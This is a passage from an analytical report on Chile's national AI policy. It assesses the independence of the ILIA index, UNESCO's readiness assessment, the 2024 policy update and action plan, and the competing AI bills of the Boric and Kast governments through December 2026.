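Chile already led the index in 2023, about two years after the policy's publication, in an edition that mostly measured enabling factors. Two years is very little time for any plan to change a country's infrastructure and workforce. It seems much more likely that Chile would also have led in 2021, had the index existed, than that the policy produced its lead.

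ILIA has no measurement from before the policy, so this remains an inference. The British consultancy Oxford Insights has ranked governments' readiness for AI since 2017, but it measures how well placed they are to use AI in public services, and it changed its method substantially in 2020. A change in Chile's rank between the early and later editions would also be poor evidence of the policy's effect.

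### How independent the index is

CENIA has an interest in Chile doing well. Álvaro Soto, its founding director, sat on the expert committees for both versions of the policy and helped coordinate the 2025 index, which scores that policy. The acknowledgements in the 2025 report include both ANID, the state agency that funds CENIA, and José Guridi, who coordinated the drafting of the 2021 policy.

Antonia Moreno is both ILIA's executive secretary and CENIA's head of public advocacy, and she praised Chile's lead when the 2026 results came out, according to Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026). The 2025 report also presents two CENIA projects as success stories: Latam-GPT, an open language model for the region, and a mass AI training programme. One sub-indicator is whether a country has AI research centres, and CENIA is presumably one of those counted for Chile.

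On the other side, CENIA does not work alone. Three of the report's seven coordinators were ECLAC officials, and ECLAC's guidelines were the basis for scoring national strategies, the part where a conflict of interest would matter most. The European Union paid for the work. Much of the data comes from outside bodies, including the ITU, LinkedIn, GitHub and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses how countries protect rights in their use of AI. (Because two of its measures feed into ILIA, it is not a fully separate check on Chile's place.)

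The method is also public. A companion volume by Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, covers the weights, the treatment of missing data, corrections to the previous edition's scores and the advisory committee's role. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, though the same team decided what to measure.

The marks show no consistent bias towards Chile. The researchers gave it full marks for having a data protection law and an authority to enforce it, although the main provisions of the new law were not yet in force. That looks generous, and it was worth up to 1.5 points. But they were strict about the age of Chile's strategy, which got a third of the marks despite its update. Brazil also published its first strategy in 2021 but got full marks for age, apparently because the researchers dated it by a newer plan. Brazil also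 came out ahead in the scoring of policy documents, the part of the ranking that CENIA could have tilted most easily.

The choice of indicators probably matters more than any of these marks. Brazil and Mexico have 68% of the region's active AI researchers, and Brazil has nearly all of its computing power, so a ranking by size would put Brazil first. ILIA is meant to measure how mature each country's AI sector is, and it adjusts at least some figures for population, which helps smaller countries like Chile and Uruguay. This is a reasonable way to compare countries of such different sizes, but Chile leads Brazil by only 3 points and could easily have lost first place under a somewhat different set of indicators.

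## The UNESCO assessment, the 2024 update and the change of course in 2026

The National AI Policy was meant to last until 2031, but Boric's government reopened it in 2023, mainly because of ChatGPT. Aisén Etcheverry called the 2021 experts back together a month after she became science minister, according to Mediabanco. Etcheverry, who had sat on their committee, told them that in less than three years the focus had moved from developing the technology to its effects on society.

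The experts discussed automation, cybersecurity and whether Chile should regulate AI through general principles or more specific laws. Etcheverry was cautious about regulation. She wanted to be clear about what Chile would regulate and to study the European, American and Chinese models first, since she thought each reflected the strategic position of the country or bloc behind it. A year later, her government sent Congress a bill based on the European model.

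The Ministerio de Ciencia's edition of the new text lists the 11 members of the committee that advised on the update. Some had a stake in the earlier work, including Álvaro Soto of CENIA and María Paz Hermosilla, who led the centre at Adolfo Ibáñez University that runs Ethical Algorithms. But it also included Martín Tironi, who has a doctorate from a French centre for the sociology of innovation, a field not represented on the 2021 committee.

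### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, a month after Chile presented its policy. Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, which measures how prepared a country is to follow the recommendation. The assessment has five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural.

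The work had three stages. A questionnaire on the five dimensions produced a diagnosis of AI in Chile. Then, in June and July 2023, the Ministry of Science and UNESCO held discussions on the future of work, democracy, government, regulation, the environment, and people's dealings with AI in health, education and security. More than 200 people took part in six regions, and more than 100 experts joined online. The third stage was a set of 20 recommendations. (In the decree that enacts the update, Ministerio de Ciencia describes this as a process that brought in people from every region, which is hard to square with meetings in six of Chile's 16.)

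Foresight Consultancy ran the assessment and drafted the report. Its team included José Guridi, who coordinated the 2021 policy, and Julio Pertuzé, who co-wrote with Guridi the article defending it. The assessment was therefore partly the work of people judging their own policy, with information from the ministry responsible for it.

UNESCO calls the policy's governance structures "robust" and its survival under a second government remarkable, but it also makes some serious criticisms. It recommends giving the interministerial committee, which was supposed to carry out the policy, powers beyond "sporadic consultations". This suggests that the committee had not been doing much. UNESCO also recommends reviewing the status of the action plan, which the ministry had published two years earlier.

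Guridi's double role may matter most in the ranking of the recommendations. UNESCO gave low priority to early ways of assessing whether the policy was working, along with a study of public trust in AI and a working group on patents. Without such an assessment, nobody could tell which parts of the 2021 plan deserved to continue. There is no evidence that Guridi influenced the ranking, but an outside team would have had less reason to give assessment a low priority.

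### What UNESCO found and recommended

The experts who took part named nine obstacles to AI policy in Chile. Several are familiar from the 2021 action plan: ministries with different priorities, too little money, a four-year presidential term, and officials who know little about the technology. They also said nobody had analysed the ethics of systems already in use on vulnerable groups such as children. Derechos Digitales had made much the same complaint about Alerta Niñez.

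The UNESCO assessment found serious gaps in Chile's regulation. The country's privacy law dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of the 60 amendments proposed since then. No single authority enforced the law, and nobody had to tell citizens or consumers when they were dealing with an AI system.

The findings on public procurement are less consistent. The foreword states that Chile had no rules for buying AI systems, but the diagnosis describes standard tender terms that the state purchasing agency, ChileCompra, had issued in December 2022. The terms came out of the Ethical Algorithms project. UNESCO calls them a binding norm in one passage and a guideline in another, and says nobody had yet evaluated whether they worked.

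Data was another weak point. Chile came 75th of 195 countries in an international inventory of open data and had no official open-data policy, though the government was preparing technical standards and a new portal. There were also few statistics on how companies used AI or how many people with AI skills they employed, so UNESCO suggested changing the national technology survey to collect them.

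UNESCO unfairly criticized the 2021 policy for not explicitly including the principles of the UNESCO recommendation, which did not exist when Couve presented the policy. It was reasonable, however, to ask for them in an update.

Each of the 20 recommendations came with responsible institutions and a timetable. Besides passing the data protection and cybersecurity bills, the main ones were to:

- create a specialised body to monitor AI and propose rules for it
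- ban unacceptable uses, such as mass surveillance without proper consent
- test AI products in sandboxes
- help municipalities write AI strategies of their own
- teach AI and its ethics in schools
- update the policy and write an action plan for 2024–2026

UNESCO also wanted Chile to simplify permits for data centres and, over the same two years, to study how much energy and water AI uses. It did not say what Chile should do if the study showed a need for stricter permits.

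### The Santiago meeting and the consultation

UNESCO had suggested presenting the updated policy at a regional summit in Santiago in October 2023. The update was not ready, but the summit went ahead on 23 and 24 October with 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries, according to the local news site La Región Hoy. Chile organised it with UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. Etcheverry wanted the countries to agree on a common voice in global debates about AI, "hopefully" with Chile representing them.

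The countries signed the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI and set up a regional council. The ministry had wanted a common regional position since it drafted the 2021 policy. The declaration did not require any government to pass laws.

The ministry then held an online consultation on its proposed changes from 15 January to 15 March 2024. According to Semanario Local, the consultation covered only the third axis, on governance and ethics, so participants could not comment on talent, infrastructure or companies' use of AI. It drew 640 participants, about three times as many as the 2021 online consultation.

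Semanario Local reported at the launch that between 78.3% and 91.7% of respondents agreed with each proposal. The ministry had again asked people how strongly they agreed, the format Derechos Digitales had criticised three years earlier. Few people oppose protecting children or the environment, so high agreement is weak evidence that the proposed measures were good.

### What changed in the policy

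The update kept the three axes, the 2031 horizon and, outside the third axis, most of the 2021 objectives. The Ministry of Science marks the new objectives in its edition of the text.

| Axis | Objectives from 2021 | New objectives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Development and adoption | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Governance and ethics | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Whole policy | 19 | 15 | 34 |

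The only new objective in the first two axes is ethics training for officials and the public, and a version of it also appears in the third. So Boric's government rewrote the third axis and left Piñera's policy on talent, infrastructure, research and industry largely unchanged.

The third axis, renamed "governance and ethics", gained five themes: international coordination, the environment and climate crisis, inclusion and non-discrimination, children and adolescents, and culture and heritage. It kept gender, work, intellectual property and cybersecurity, but consumer protection was no longer a separate theme.

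Some of the additions address gaps in the 2021 policy. For instance, that policy had no chapter on the environment, and the update adds one that covers the use of AI to predict fires and floods and the electricity that data centres consume. The chapter on work has three new objectives, including a review of labour law to protect workers from technological change. The update also treats disinformation and digital violence as matters for research and education because of their effects on mental health.

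The four principles became three: ethical and responsible use centred on people, sustainable development, and international cooperation with many kinds of participants. The first is now much more specific, with seven guidelines that include human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. The guidelines' headings match almost exactly the seven requirements that an EU expert group published in 2019.

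The revision slightly weakened the wording of the commitment to human rights, replacing "unrestricted respect" for them with respect for people's rights and dignity. The change probably matters less than the new guidelines, but it is odd in a revision that was supposed to strengthen ethics.

Some measurable goals also disappeared. In the table of objectives in its own edition, the Ministerio de Ciencia aimed to match the OECD average for women working on AI in industry and for economic growth from AI. In the official gazette, it promised only to move towards "equitable participation" and to promote growth. It kept the goal of matching the OECD in AI research. A footnote gives 2.74 for the OECD average and 0.33 for Chile, apparently total research spending as a percentage of GDP, so closing that gap by 2031 would take an eightfold increase.

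The baseline was also still missing. The ministry still describes AI adoption in Chile as low and reliable data on it as scarce, and it kept the 2021 objective of creating indicators. Yet at the launch Etcheverry said that 24% of microbusinesses, 30% of small and medium-sized firms and 35% of large ones were "incorporating" AI, which could mean anything from using a free chatbot to redesigning a factory.

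### The second action plan

Etcheverry presented the update at the presidential palace in May 2024, with UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, beside her. The action plan, released at the same time, contained 177 measures, 100 of which were due before Boric left office.

Ministries had committed to those deadlines, a clear improvement on the 2021 plan. Semanario Local gives these examples, with the responsible ministry in parentheses: rules for publishing health data (health), guidelines to protect children (social development), a study of AI's effects on the creative industries (culture) and AI policies for cybersecurity (interior).

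Most of these examples commit a ministry to writing a document, and the ministry can complete the measure by publishing it, whether or not anyone follows it. A hundred completed measures would therefore be weak evidence that children or patients were better protected, though they would be good evidence that the ministries had kept working on AI.

Funding was again missing. The government announced no total budget for the 177 measures, although UNESCO had advised it to secure the plan through decrees or the national budget. The plan's legal position was also weak, because the decree, signed in April 2024 but not published until January 2025, approves the policy and leaves the details to an action plan to be drawn up "in the future".

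It is unclear how many of the 100 measures the ministries delivered. UNESCO proposed a compliance report for 2025, but no official tally seems to have come out before Boric left office in March 2026. The other 77 measures depended on his successor.

### The AI bill

The government cannot fine anyone under the policy, so in May 2024 Boric's administration also sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems. A group of legislators had introduced their own bill in April 2023, and Congress has since handled the two together. The Chamber of Deputies passed the combined text in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

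Like the EU's AI Act, the bill imposes more duties on systems that could do more harm. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk:** banned. This covers social scoring, manipulation that causes harm, and live biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions.
- **High risk:** allowed under strict limits, for example in education, employment, health and public order.
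- **Limited risk:** allowed with lighter duties.
- **No evident risk:** everything else.

The bill covers companies that supply, import, distribute or use AI systems. A supervisory body (the data protection agency, in the government's original text) would audit high-risk systems and issue fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or about US$1.4 million at December 2026 values.

One objection to the bill is that Chile's AI industry is too small to bear European levels of paperwork. Boric's government partly addressed this by proposing that companies classify their own systems and launch them without a certificate. This keeps compliance costs low, but a company could put a dangerous system in a low-risk category and go unnoticed until something went wrong. The bill's protection therefore depends heavily on whether the supervisor has enough staff to check companies' classifications.

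### The Kast government's replacement

José Antonio Kast, the founder of the right-wing Republican Party, became president in March 2026. In August, his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, set six priorities for 2026–2030 and announced a new approach to the AI law. *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* (Arriaza, 2026) reports that she said Chile had to create with AI as well as consume it.

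Lincolao called Boric's bill "incongruous" and objected to its reliance on European law, which focuses on preventing risks and banning certain uses of AI. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), she looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation. She planned a "substitute amendment", which replaces a bill's whole text without restarting its passage through Congress.

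Lincolao's version would have no risk categories. According to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she wanted to allow development, testing and experimentation at every level, and warned that a country that only observes is "a passenger". In Gómez's interview *Ximena Lincolao* (2026), she called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma and said that fear paralyses. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training in response.

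Lincolao has a point about fear, and Chile would gain little from copying rules designed for a much larger market. But if innovation and safety are compatible, that is also a reason to keep safety rules. Risk categories spare harmless products from strict rules. Without them, lawmakers would need another way to set stricter rules for a program that screens job applicants than for one that recommends songs.

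Her critics have mostly asked what would protect people instead. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* that experts warned that the government had to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Gandolfi (2026) argued in *Ley de IA en Chile* that whether to speed AI up or hold it back was the wrong debate, and that Chile should look for a governance model that protects people and builds the country's own AI capacity.

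Lincolao also met resistance inside the government. Her draft offered technology companies 100% accelerated depreciation, which generally lets a firm deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable income at once rather than over several years. Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the finance ministry objected to the cost, and that the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress had technical and legal doubts about the draft. T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reports that Finance Minister Jorge Quiroz's team rejected the tax benefit.

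Meanwhile, the Senate's science committee grew tired of waiting and in November 2026 unanimously approved the existing bill in principle, setting 4 December as the deadline for amendments. The senators knew that the government was preparing a replacement, so their vote showed that they wanted some kind of AI law, but not that they all wanted this one.

The government filed the replacement on the day of the deadline. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state, and leaves penalties to other laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are left for later debate, so the finance ministry has prevailed, at least for now.

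The change to penalties matters more than the freedom from prior authorisation, since Boric's bill did not require companies to get a certificate either. Where an AI system misuses personal data, the new data protection law could still apply, and its main provisions were due to take effect three days before the government filed its text. But that law has no obvious equivalent to a general ban on social scoring or harmful manipulation. People harmed in other ways would have to rely on consumer, labour or health law, which legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind.

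As of early December 2026, neither version is law. If the Senate adopts the replacement, it has to go back to the Chamber of Deputies, which passed a very different text.

The 2024 update appears to remain in force. A change of president does not cancel a decree, and no repeal seems to have been published. But because the policy creates no enforceable duties, the government can stop working on the remaining measures without repealing it.
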